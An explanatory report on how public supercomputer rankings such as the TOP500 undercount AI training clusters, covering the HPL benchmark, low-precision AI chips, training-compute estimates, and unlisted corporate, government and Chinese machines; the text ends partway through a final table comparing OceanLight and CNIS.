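# Tracking large AI training runs through public supercomputer lists, and what the lists miss

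## What does a supercomputer list measure, and what does it have to do with AI training?

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but it omits most of the machines that companies use to train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. First place on the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) went to LineShine, a machine at a national centre in Shenzhen that drew about 42 megawatts during the ranking's test. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the largest AI data centre had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. IT power is the electricity that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. That data centre, in New Carlisle, Indiana, belongs to Amazon and is used by the AI company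 Anthropic. Its figure is about 25 times LineShine's, though the comparison is rough because one is a capacity and the other a measured draw. The next two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, have more than 800 megawatts each. None of the three AI sites appears in the TOP500's top ten.

### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 list began in 1993, and a new edition comes out every June and November. It ranks machines by floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine completes each second. One such operation is a FLOP. Five machines on the current list reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or one exaflop.

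Entry is voluntary. A machine's owner or manufacturer runs a standard test program, called a benchmark, and submits the result with a description of the machine that covers its manufacturer, location, processors and field of use. The list's compilers then contact a random sample of sites to check the details, according to the TOP500's entry rules. They promise to cover only the most powerful systems "known to us", according to the TOP500's description of the list. If nobody submits a result, a machine will generally be absent, however fast it is. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, a trade-press report on the November 2025 list, mentions that some operators run the benchmark when they test a new machine but never submit the score. Companies and governments have different reasons for staying off the list.

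The benchmark is HPL, short for High Performance LINPACK. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it "in some sense, an accident". It descends from a table of timings in the 1979 manual for LINPACK, a software library for linear algebra. The table helped users estimate how long their own problems would take.

HPL times a machine as it solves a very large system of linear equations. The program fills an n-by-n matrix with random numbers, which are the coefficients of n equations in n unknowns. It then factors the matrix into two triangular ones, swapping rows to keep rounding errors small, and uses them to find the unknowns by substitution. Nearly all the work is in the factoring, which takes about ⅔n³ operations. The score is the operation count, which is known in advance, divided by the time in seconds.

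The TOP500 bars shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the textbook way, because a machine that used it would finish sooner and get credit for arithmetic it never did. All the arithmetic must use full 64-bit numbers, so the rules also bar solutions computed at lower accuracy and then refined, as well as software that uses whole numbers to imitate accurate arithmetic.

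Operators may choose n, and they pick a large value because bigger problems keep the processors busy more of the time. The usual advice is to make the matrix fill about 80% of the machine's memory. For LineShine, n was 37.6 million, so the matrix alone would take up about 11 petabytes. The formula gives about 3.6×10²² operations, so at the speed Meuer and colleagues list, the run must have lasted around four and a half hours.

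Each entry lists two speeds. Rmax is the best speed the machine achieved on HPL, and it determines the ranking. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, which TOP500 calls a "paper computation". It is the number of operations the processors can complete in each clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. A chip that does 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second has a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s, which no program can exceed. Real programs fall short because processors wait for data from memory or from each other. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, or 80% of its theoretical 2.736. El Capitan, an American machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has a higher peak of 2.821 exaflops but ranks second because it reached only 1.809 on HPL.

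TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* concedes that an HPL score does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can". The score was still a serviceable guide for laboratories running scientific simulations. Its more specific defect for AI is that it measures performance in 64-bit arithmetic.

### AI chips and precision

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to represent each number. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares it to the choice between writing a sum of money to the cent and rounding it to the nearest billion. Higher precision takes more memory and computation. Many scientific calculations need it because small errors can pile up over billions of steps. Neural network training can mostly use lower precision because it consists of many small, noisy adjustments, and a little rounding in each does little harm. Developers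 trained with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8.

Chip designers followed them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) states that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. For example, the technical reference *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8.

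Eagle and Fugaku, both in the TOP500's top ten, have similar HPL scores but differ widely in 8-bit performance. Eagle is a Microsoft cluster of H100s, while Fugaku is a Japanese scientific machine without GPUs or any other chips optimised for low precision. On HPL, Eagle reaches 5.6×10¹⁷ FLOP/s and Fugaku 4.4×10¹⁷, a lead of about a quarter for Eagle. At 8 bits, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at 2.9×10¹⁹ and Fugaku at 4.3×10¹⁸, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Eagle's 8-bit figure implies somewhat under 15,000 H100s. Dividing its HPL score among them gives about 4×10¹³ FLOP/s per chip, roughly a twenty-fifth of the chip's theoretical 16-bit performance.

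The TOP500 leaves out most AI supercomputers and may rank the AI capacity of those it includes in the wrong order. The ranking problem is less serious because the entries usually name the chips. Pilz and colleagues used the list as a source for their own database. Where an entry reported the total number of accelerator cores, they divided it by the number of cores per chip to get a chip count, from which they could calculate the speed at any precision. This method doesn't work for machines that aren't on the list. Even after adding data from company announcements, news reports and thousands of web searches, they estimated that their database covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

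The missing machines also distort the apparent pace of change. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Yet the top ten did not change between June and November 2026, and the November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). A reader who saw only the list might conclude that giant computers were being built more slowly.

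Those data centres contain chips of different types and generations, so comparing them requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100, with chips usually compared by their 8-bit speed. A chip with twice the H100's peak counts as two. By this measure, New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, compared with fewer than 15,000 for Eagle, which is seventh in the TOP500.

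The unit is convenient but crude, because it doesn't account for memory or the network between the chips. The network matters a great deal for training, since the chips must keep exchanging results and a slow connection leaves them idle. A cluster is a set of AI chips on one site with links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A hundred thousand chips in scattered server rooms would count as the same number of H100-equivalents as a hundred thousand in one cluster, but they would be far less useful for training a single large model.

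### From a cluster to a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. It is a quantity of work, in FLOP, while FLOP/s is a speed. The two are easy to confuse, and the link between them is a short formula:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that the training job achieves. It is analogous to the ratio of Rmax to Rpeak on the TOP500, but tends to be lower because training is less regular than HPL and the chips spend more time waiting for memory and network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

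The same guide uses ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI trained in 2020, as a worked example. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a V100-day is one chip running for one day, so 2,500 chips running for a day give the same total as 25 chips running for a hundred days. At 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

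Colossus 1, the Memphis site of the company now called SpaceXAI, had about 100,000 H100s when it took the record in September 2024. Each chip's 16-bit peak rounds up to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it delivers 4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to roughly 3×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 40,000 times as much as ImageGPT.

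An outsider might know the number of chips quite well and have only a vague idea of the other terms. The effect on the answer is easy to see:

| Length of run | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.2×10²⁶ | 1.6×10²⁶ | 1.9×10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 2.3×10²⁶ | 3.1×10²⁶ | 3.9×10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 4.7×10²⁶ | 6.2×10²⁶ | 7.8×10²⁶ |

The largest figure is more than six times the smallest, even though both describe the same cluster. Duration accounts for more of this range than utilisation, because engineers everywhere face similar bottlenecks, while a company can stop a run whenever it likes. Precision is also uncertain. If the developer trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation, every figure in the table would double.

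The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is the one for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, which used approximately 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster in the example would need about 145 days to do that much computation at 40% utilisation. A site with 700,000 H100-equivalents would need three weeks if it used all of them for the run.

Training compute can also be estimated without looking at the hardware. For a typical language model, the estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, times the number of passes over that data. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. But those details have to come from the developer, so an outsider who can see only the building has to base the estimate on the chips.

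### Why anyone counts

Compute attracts attention partly because frontier training uses so much of it. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Compute is also easier for outsiders to observe than training data or algorithms, which can cross a border on a hard drive. AI chips draw around 1,000 watts each, and a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, which is few enough to count. A developer who wants to use 100,000 of them together needs a building and a power supply large enough to run them.

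Pilz and colleagues write that compute enables AI progress and could be a tool for governing it. They add that information about compute can help a government judge its country's standing in AI or plan its electricity grid. Several governments already impose duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a certain amount of compute. But compute is an input, not a measure of what a model can do, and a developer with better methods can get more out of the same amount.

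### Machines, users and runs

People who ask where frontier AI is being trained usually want to know what machines exist, who uses them, and what those users are training. Evidence can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

The TOP500 deals almost entirely with the first. Eagle's entry shows that Microsoft had a large H100 cluster, and gives its two speeds and the year, 2023. It places the machine in the United States, but lists the town as "None" and leaves the power field blank. It describes the machine's use only as "Industry", and doesn't show whose models ran on it.

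Who owns a supercomputer is weak evidence of who uses it, because customers can rent these machines and work on them remotely. Epoch AI's data-centre table lists owners and users in separate columns, and the two often differ. Amazon owns New Carlisle, but Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and develops its own models, but the table lists Anthropic as the user. OpenAI and Microsoft both use Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and the table doesn't show how many chips each uses. Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute each developer uses, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes from how much each owns.

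Even a site with one known user may serve several purposes. Besides training, developers need chips for research experiments and for inference (running finished models to answer customers' requests), and they can split a data centre among these uses or switch it from one to another. An inventory of machines supplies the formula's chip count and peak speed, but not how many of those chips were used for a particular model, for how many days or at what utilisation. The developer knows these details, but the building's owner may know only some of them.

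## Why are the largest company-owned AI clusters missing from the TOP500?

The owners of the largest AI clusters don't enter them in the TOP500, most likely because an entry would take up computing time, win few customers and give competitors an exact chip count. Companies are allowed to enter, and oil companies, chip makers and some cloud providers do. Even if all the largest AI clusters were on the list, the benchmark would rank some of the newest far too low, because it measures 64-bit speed, which Nvidia has cut on some recent chips.

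### The November 2026 list

TOP500 published its 68th edition on 16 November 2026. Public research centres run all of the top five:

| Machine | Site | HPL score (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.353 | 24.6 |
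| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1.012 | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 |

The list had 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the total, which TOP500 (2026) called a "historic low". The list a year earlier had 45, and The Next Platform had already called that weak. The highest newcomer, the South Korean machine HANGANG, came 12th with 342.6 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). The combined score of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops.

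The Russian publisher Открытые системы reported in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) that the list's organisers noted a shift towards AI "factories", and from machines built for record speed to machines that process large volumes of work for many users. In *Оновлення рейтингу TOP500 зафіксувало незмінну першу десятку суперкомп'ютерів* (2026), the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение attributed the shortage of newcomers to hardware going to commercial AI data centres. Shilov (2026) made the same connection in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

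That may well be right, but the count of new systems can't establish it, because it includes only machines whose owners submitted a score. The count falls when laboratories buy less, but also when buyers don't submit their results. Money is another possible cause. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, blamed budgets more than technology for the slow growth of scientific machines, and the year before, The Next Platform had pointed to upgrade and funding cycles.

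### What a company would gain and lose by entering

Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why cloud companies don't submit their clusters to the TOP500. One is that running HPL takes a cluster and its engineers away from training models or serving customers, which are worth more.

By a rough estimate, entering the TOP500 could cost a company millions of dollars in lost rent. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A matrix that filled 80% of the memory would have about 28 million rows, and solving the equations at the speed per chip that Microsoft's Eagle achieved would take a little over an hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an assumed price, the run would cost about $200,000. Preparation would cost more, since engineers need trial runs to tune the program and find faulty parts. If those took up the whole cluster for three days, they would cost about $14 million.

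That is a lot to pay for a TOP500 listing, but a company that badly wanted first place could afford it, since the cluster itself costs far more. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had cost $7 billion by March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips.

A company that rents out AI chips gains little from first place on the TOP500. A national laboratory can use a high rank to justify its public funding and attract researchers, but the company competes on price, availability and reliability. The HPL score that determines the ranking is a poor guide to how fast a customer's model will train, and the customers for the largest clusters are a handful of AI developers who can test the hardware themselves.

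A TOP500 entry would also let competitors quickly work out how many chips a new cluster has. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies sometimes publish promotional posts about their systems but often stay vague about how many large systems they have and how big these are, so that competitors learn less about their strategy. The list's core count adds the CPU cores to the GPUs' multiprocessors, the blocks into which Nvidia divides a chip. A server of the type used in Eagle has eight H100s with 132 multiprocessors each and two 48-core CPUs, which makes 1,152 cores. Eagle's entry gives 2,073,600 cores, which is exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s.

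Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because some companies publicize their chip counts, as xAI did with Colossus. Staying off the list lets a company choose which figures to release and when. Pilz and colleagues don't quote any company on its reasons, so weighing the motives is a matter of judgement. The lack of any benefit from being listed probably matters most, since it applies to companies that publicize their chip counts as well as those that keep them secret.

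### The companies that do enter

Eni, an Italian energy company, holds sixth place with HPC7 and eighth with HPC6. ExxonMobil was 17th in June. Oil and gas companies use supercomputers for simulations and for mapping underground rock, which is much closer to the work the TOP500 was made for than AI training is. They don't rent out AI chips or compete to train the best chatbot, so an exact chip count reveals little.

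The largest data-centre companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the US. These five owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Открытые системы. But only Microsoft has AI clusters in the first 250 places of the June 2026 TOP500 list.

Microsoft has eight entries on the TOP500, with a combined score of about 757 petaflops. Eagle accounts for three quarters of that. The other seven are small. Reindeer, for example, works out to 960 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Four clusters called Pioneer, one in the Netherlands and three in the US, have identical core counts and scores, which suggests Microsoft measured one and used the result for all four.

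Amazon's name appears in 190th place, but only because Descartes Labs, a company that analyses satellite images, entered a cluster it had rented from Amazon. The cluster has ordinary processors and no AI chips.

Smaller cloud companies are better represented than the largest ones. Nebius, a Dutch company, was 15th in June, and SoftBank of Japan had three machines in the top 30. Core42 of the United Arab Emirates and Yotta of India were also in the top 50. Nvidia entered several clusters of its own, including Eos at 23rd.

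The entries don't give the owners' reasons for submitting a cluster, but we can guess at them. Nvidia sells the designs of its clusters, and a good score shows buyers that a design works at scale. A young cloud company needs to convince customers, and perhaps its government, that it has a serious machine. Microsoft also sells computing to scientists and engineers, who know the TOP500 and may care about a high ranking. One or two good entries are enough for any of these purposes, so a company has no reason to enter every cluster, or its largest one.

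For someone tracking scientific computing, the list already includes too many of these companies' machines, even though it includes too few for tracking AI. Morgan leaves the machines of cloud companies and telecom companies (most of the telecoms are Chinese) out of his analysis because they are "not doing real HPC work", meaning high-performance computing for science and engineering.

### An older refusal

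The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, declined to enter its Blue Waters machine in the TOP500 in 2012, before companies began keeping their AI clusters off the list. Its reasons were unrelated to secrecy, and William Kramer, one of the project's leaders, explained them that year in the paper *Top500 versus Sustained Performance*.

Kramer objected that HPL represents only one kind of calculation, while scientists need machines that are good at many. A high rank also reflects a centre's budget more than its machine's usefulness. Centres that want a high rank can end up spending money on arithmetic speed, which raises the score, when more memory or storage may help researchers more. NCSA preferred to judge Blue Waters by how fast it ran a set of real scientific programs.

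In November 2025 The Next Platform still counted NCSA among the centres that boycott the TOP500. But the June 2026 list ranked NCSA's DeltaAI 119th, with 18 petaflops, so any boycott was not complete by then.

Blue Waters' absence from the TOP500 left a gap in the ranking, but it was a public machine and NCSA published what hardware it contained, so its computing capacity was still known. When a company neither enters a cluster in the list nor describes it publicly, outsiders have no ranking for it and no account of its capacity.

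### Why HPL misjudges AI clusters

AI has made Kramer's complaint about HPL more serious. The benchmark used to be a reasonable guide to AI performance because a machine's speeds at different precisions were highly correlated, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Summit, an Oak Ridge machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100s, was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019 and also ranked first on the TOP500.

The correlation stopped holding when chip designers added tensor cores, circuits that do matrix arithmetic at low precision. Low-precision speeds then rose much faster than 64-bit speeds. As a result, Eagle is only two places above Fugaku on the list but almost seven times as fast at 8 bits. LineShine, which leads the list, is in one respect a more extreme case than Fugaku, because it is also built entirely from ordinary processors but has five times the HPL score.

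Newer AI chips widen the gap between HPL scores and AI performance. SoftBank's CHIE-4 uses Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100. Its core count corresponds to 4,088 chips, so its score of 135.4 petaflops comes to 33 trillion FLOP/s per chip, compared with 39 trillion for Eagle, which uses H100s. The B200 therefore scores about 15% lower per chip on HPL in this comparison, even though its peak speed at 8 bits, which matters for AI, is more than twice the H100's.

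Nvidia went much further with the B300, a later version of the same generation, removing most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for low-precision ones. The chip's 64-bit peak is a little over 1 trillion FLOP/s, compared with about 37 trillion for the B200. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, returned to roughly the B200's level. Nvidia also offers software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic at higher speed on these chips, but the TOP500's rules don't allow it.

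### Where a large AI cluster would rank

Eagle's score works out to 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would score roughly 3.9 exaflops and 200,000 would score 7.8, both well ahead of LineShine's 2.2. About 56,000 H100s would match LineShine.

This assumes that the speed per chip stays the same as a cluster grows, which is optimistic. SoftBank's CHIE-3, with about 2,000 H100s, reaches 45 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Eagle is seven times as large and its speed per chip is 14% lower, though differences in tuning may explain part of that gap. But even at half of Eagle's speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would still come second, just ahead of El Capitan, and 200,000 would come first by a wide margin.

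The same method works for the newer chips. In the table, the B200 figure uses CHIE-4's speed per chip, and the B300 figure assumes that those chips also reach 89% of their peak. The last column compares the clusters by 8-bit peak speed.

| Hypothetical cluster | Estimated HPL score (exaflops) | Place in November 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3.9 | 1st | 100,000 |
| 200,000 H100s | 7.8 | 1st | 200,000 |
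| 100,000 B200s | 3.3 | 1st | about 230,000 |
| 100,000 B300s | 0.11 | about 26th | about 230,000 |

The B300 cluster would match the B200 cluster for most AI work but would score less than CHIE-4, which has one twenty-fifth as many chips. This estimate leaves out the servers' CPUs, which normally add little to a GPU cluster's score. Here they could roughly double it, and the cluster might rise about ten places, but it would still rank far too low. An owner who had spent billions on such a machine would have another reason not to submit a score.

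The H100 estimates also suggest that at least one machine has kept up with supercomputing's old rate of growth, despite the apparent stagnation on the TOP500. The Next Platform calculated in November 2025 that, if the old rate had continued, the largest machine would have a 64-bit peak of about 8 exaflops. No machine on the list comes close. At Eagle's peak speed per chip, 200,000 H100s would have nearly 12 exaflops. Colossus, which isn't on the list, had about 200,000 chips by March 2025, a quarter of them H200s.

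### HPL-MxP and MLPerf

HPL-MxP, a benchmark that TOP500 reports alongside the main ranking, suits AI hardware better than HPL. It solves the same kind of equations but does most of the arithmetic at low precision, which uses an AI chip's fastest circuits. The program first factors the matrix at low precision to get a rough solution quickly. It then measures the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, uses the rough factors to calculate a correction, and repeats these two steps until the solution is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The main list forbids this method.

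CHIE-4 ranked only 17th on the main list in November 2025, but TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe's first exascale system* lists it fifth with 3.3 exaflops, apparently on HPL-MxP. That is 24 times its HPL score. El Capitan led HPL-MxP with 16.7 exaflops, only nine times its own HPL score.

At CHIE-4's rate, about 21,000 B200s would overtake El Capitan, and 100,000 would score around 80 exaflops. Several companies have clusters that large. But the top three machines in November 2026, El Capitan, Aurora (11.6 exaflops) and Frontier (11.4), all belonged to American national laboratories.

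MLPerf is closer to real AI work. Participants train a specified model until it reaches a specified quality, and the benchmark records how long this takes, so it tests the memory, network and software as well as the chips. It is a good way to compare hardware, but it doesn't show who has the most, because participants choose how many chips to use. A company with 100,000 chips may submit a result from a few thousand.

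Pilz and colleagues consider both benchmarks better than HPL for AI but note that neither has been widely adopted. A better benchmark doesn't change the incentives, because participation is voluntary, the run still takes time on expensive hardware, and competitors can still learn something from the results. These benchmarks therefore correct the ranking only for machines whose owners take part, without revealing the missing clusters.

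### The whole list beside the world total

By a quick estimate, the TOP500 contains a little over 3% of the world's AI capacity. If all 19.57 exaflops of the list's combined HPL score came from H100s running at Eagle's speed per chip, the 500 machines would contain about 500,000 H100s. Компьютерное Обозрение cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world total has passed 15 million H100-equivalents.

This estimate treats every FLOP/s on the list as if an H100 had produced it, which mostly overstates the list's AI computing power. LineShine and Fugaku contain no AI chips but add the equivalent of nearly 70,000 H100s. Frontier counts as about 35,000 H100s, though each of its 37,632 AMD chips has only about a fifth of an H100's peak speed at 8 bits. The estimate does undervalue the B200, which counts as less than one H100 here and should count as more than two. But machines with B200s made up only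 about 0.6 exaflops of the June list, so correcting for them adds fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents. Together, the adjustments bring the total down to around 430,000, or just under 3% of 15 million. The world total has already passed 15 million, so the true share is probably lower.

The result fits the 10–20% coverage that Pilz and colleagues estimated for their own database, which drew on many sources besides the list.

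By this report's figures, the world's AI capacity is 30 to 35 times that of the whole TOP500 list. New Carlisle alone, with 690,000 H100-equivalents, has more capacity than all 500 machines on the November list combined. The Next Platform overstated the gap when it wrote that AI training systems have "many orders of magnitude more computing" than the machines on the list.

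## Which government and Chinese machines stay off the lists?

Most of China's fastest scientific supercomputers are missing from the TOP500, and the AI clusters that American intelligence agencies use appear to be missing too. The missing Chinese machines matter less for AI than their reputation suggests. OceanLight and CNIS, two unlisted machines whose specifications researchers have published, together match only about 27,000 H100s in 16-bit speed. The public evidence on the American agencies' clusters is mostly contract values, which are a poor guide to the number of chips.

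### Classified work and unnamed owners

A machine used for secret work can still appear on the list. The US government uses El Capitan, in second place, to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). The weapons simulations are classified, but the hardware isn't. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives El Capitan 11,520 nodes (separate computers) with four AMD chips each. Each chip is about as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so El Capitan has roughly 46,000 H100-equivalents.

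An agency can also enter a machine without naming itself. In November 2014, a Cray CS-Storm took tenth place with a score of 3.6 petaflops, and its entry gave the site only as "Government, United States". The entry named the manufacturer and the chips, but analysts couldn't tell which agency had the machine, and they would have struggled to recognise it in a contract or a budget.

### American machines that appear on no list

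US defence and intelligence agencies buy much of their computing as a service, and the public usually learns only that a contract exists. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud computing to the intelligence agencies. A year later Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to provide the National Security Agency (NSA) with high-performance computing, partly for AI. In December 2022 the Defense Department signed a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, covering work at every classification level. In mid-2025 it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security.

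It's hard to estimate the number of chips from these sums. The NSA contract averages $200 million a year, enough to rent about 11,000 H100s at an assumed $2 an hour each, which is fewer than Microsoft has in Eagle. But the contract also covers storage, ordinary processors and support, and the NSA may own other machines. The Defense Department's $9 billion is only a ceiling on what it may order, and it covers ordinary office computing as well as AI.

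In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That would exceed New Carlisle's current capacity, though it would be spread over several sites. Amazon didn't say how it would divide the capacity among its secret, top-secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handle sensitive but unclassified work.

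These announcements are about all that is public. None gives the number of AI chips in a classified facility, and none shows an intelligence agency training a frontier model of its own. The lack of such an announcement is weak evidence that no agency has done so, because an agency that had would be unlikely to announce it.

### How China left the TOP500

China's missing machines are better documented, because its scientists went on publishing papers about computers that their institutions didn't enter.

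Tianhe-1 gave China its first No. 1 in 2010. Tianhe-2 then led six lists in a row from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight led four in 2016 and 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). China also caught up with the United States in the number of systems on the list when TaihuLight first appeared (TOP500, 2016).

By then the United States had begun to impose sanctions. Its Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2015 the department added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the military university that had designed both Tianhe machines, and Intel could no longer supply chips for Tianhe-2's upgrade. TaihuLight used processors designed in China. The department added Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in 2019, and the national supercomputing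 centres in Wuxi, Shenzhen, Jinan and Zhengzhou in 2021.

Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the halt in submissions to around 2021, after these additions, while Reuters puts it in 2023. Both may be right if China stopped submitting its largest machines in 2021 but kept submitting smaller ones for another two years. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit. He thought the aim was to avoid American attention. By November 2026, China had only 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Lin (2026) in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*.

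Two exascale machines from this period, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific supercomputing. OceanLight is the successor to TaihuLight, and NUDT built Tianhe-3. Competitors for the prize normally describe the computer they used, so their papers can include much of the information a TOP500 entry would give.

The size of OceanLight, for example, appears in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), a paper about burning fuel. The machine has 102,400 nodes, each with a 64-bit peak of 13.8 trillion FLOP/s, for a total of 1.42 exaflops. TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak on HPL. At the same efficiency, OceanLight would score about 1.05 exaflops and take fourth place on the November 2026 list. A team using OceanLight won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2021,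 when Fugaku led the TOP500 with 0.44 exaflops. If OceanLight was already about as large then, it was more than twice as fast as Fugaku.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another unlisted exascale machine in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They call it China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS) and used it, along with LineShine, to train AI models that predict the forces between atoms. They report that it has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, 45,056 in total. They list the chips' speed and memory in detail but otherwise describe them only in generic terms, without naming a manufacturer.

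Such discretion makes it easy to count chips twice. Sugon announced in April 2026 that it had put 60,000 AI processors into service in Zhengzhou (Ma, 2026, *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*). CNIS could be part of that cluster or a separate machine, so an analyst who adds both to a national total may be counting the same chips twice.

### LineShine's processors and its entry

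LineShine's processor, the LX2, has 304 cores that use an instruction set from the British company Arm. Each core has its own matrix circuits, so the processor can do some of the work that GPUs do in other machines. The processor package also includes 32 gigabytes of fast memory. Dongarra inspected the machine in Shenzhen, but his report gives neither the chip's manufacturer nor the process used to make it.

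The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research has attributed the LX2 to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, is the most likely manufacturer because US controls rule out TSMC, but nobody has confirmed either company's role. The flame paper had already described a 256-node pilot system with LX2 processors in August 2025, ten months before LineShine reached the TOP500.

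LineShine's designers seem to have thought they were free to enter the machine in the lists because the government hadn't paid for it. Dongarra heard this explanation in China and told the New York Times. World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reproduces the Times report. The explanation is second-hand and hard to check, and the machine is in a national supercomputing centre.

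Other motives are plausible too. Tom's Hardware notes that a machine built from Chinese parts leaves Washington no foreign supplier to cut off. The Shenzhen centre had also been on the Entity List for five years, so it had less to lose from attention than an organisation still buying American chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology-policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls were useless. China would welcome Dongarra's conclusion, reported in *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Ling, 2026), that it could develop technology as good as what already exists, or perhaps better, despite the controls.

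One entry doesn't show that China has resumed submitting its big systems to TOP500. In November 2026 TOP500 noted that "no other big system from China was reported", and OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS were still missing from the list.

### What LineShine can do for AI

LineShine is poorly suited to training frontier models. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, with 7.92 exaflops. That score is 3.6 times its HPL score, while El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is about nine times its HPL score.

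The difference comes from the chips. The LX2 doubles its speed each time the precision halves, so its 16-bit peak is four times its 64-bit peak. For CNIS's accelerators the ratio is 14. CNIS therefore has little more than half of LineShine's 64-bit peak but nearly twice its 16-bit peak:

| Machine | On the November 2026 list? | 64-bit peak (exaflops) | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | H100s with the same 16-bit peak |
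|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | No | 1.42 | 5.7 | about 5,700 |
| CNIS | No | 1.47 | 21.2 | about 21,000 |
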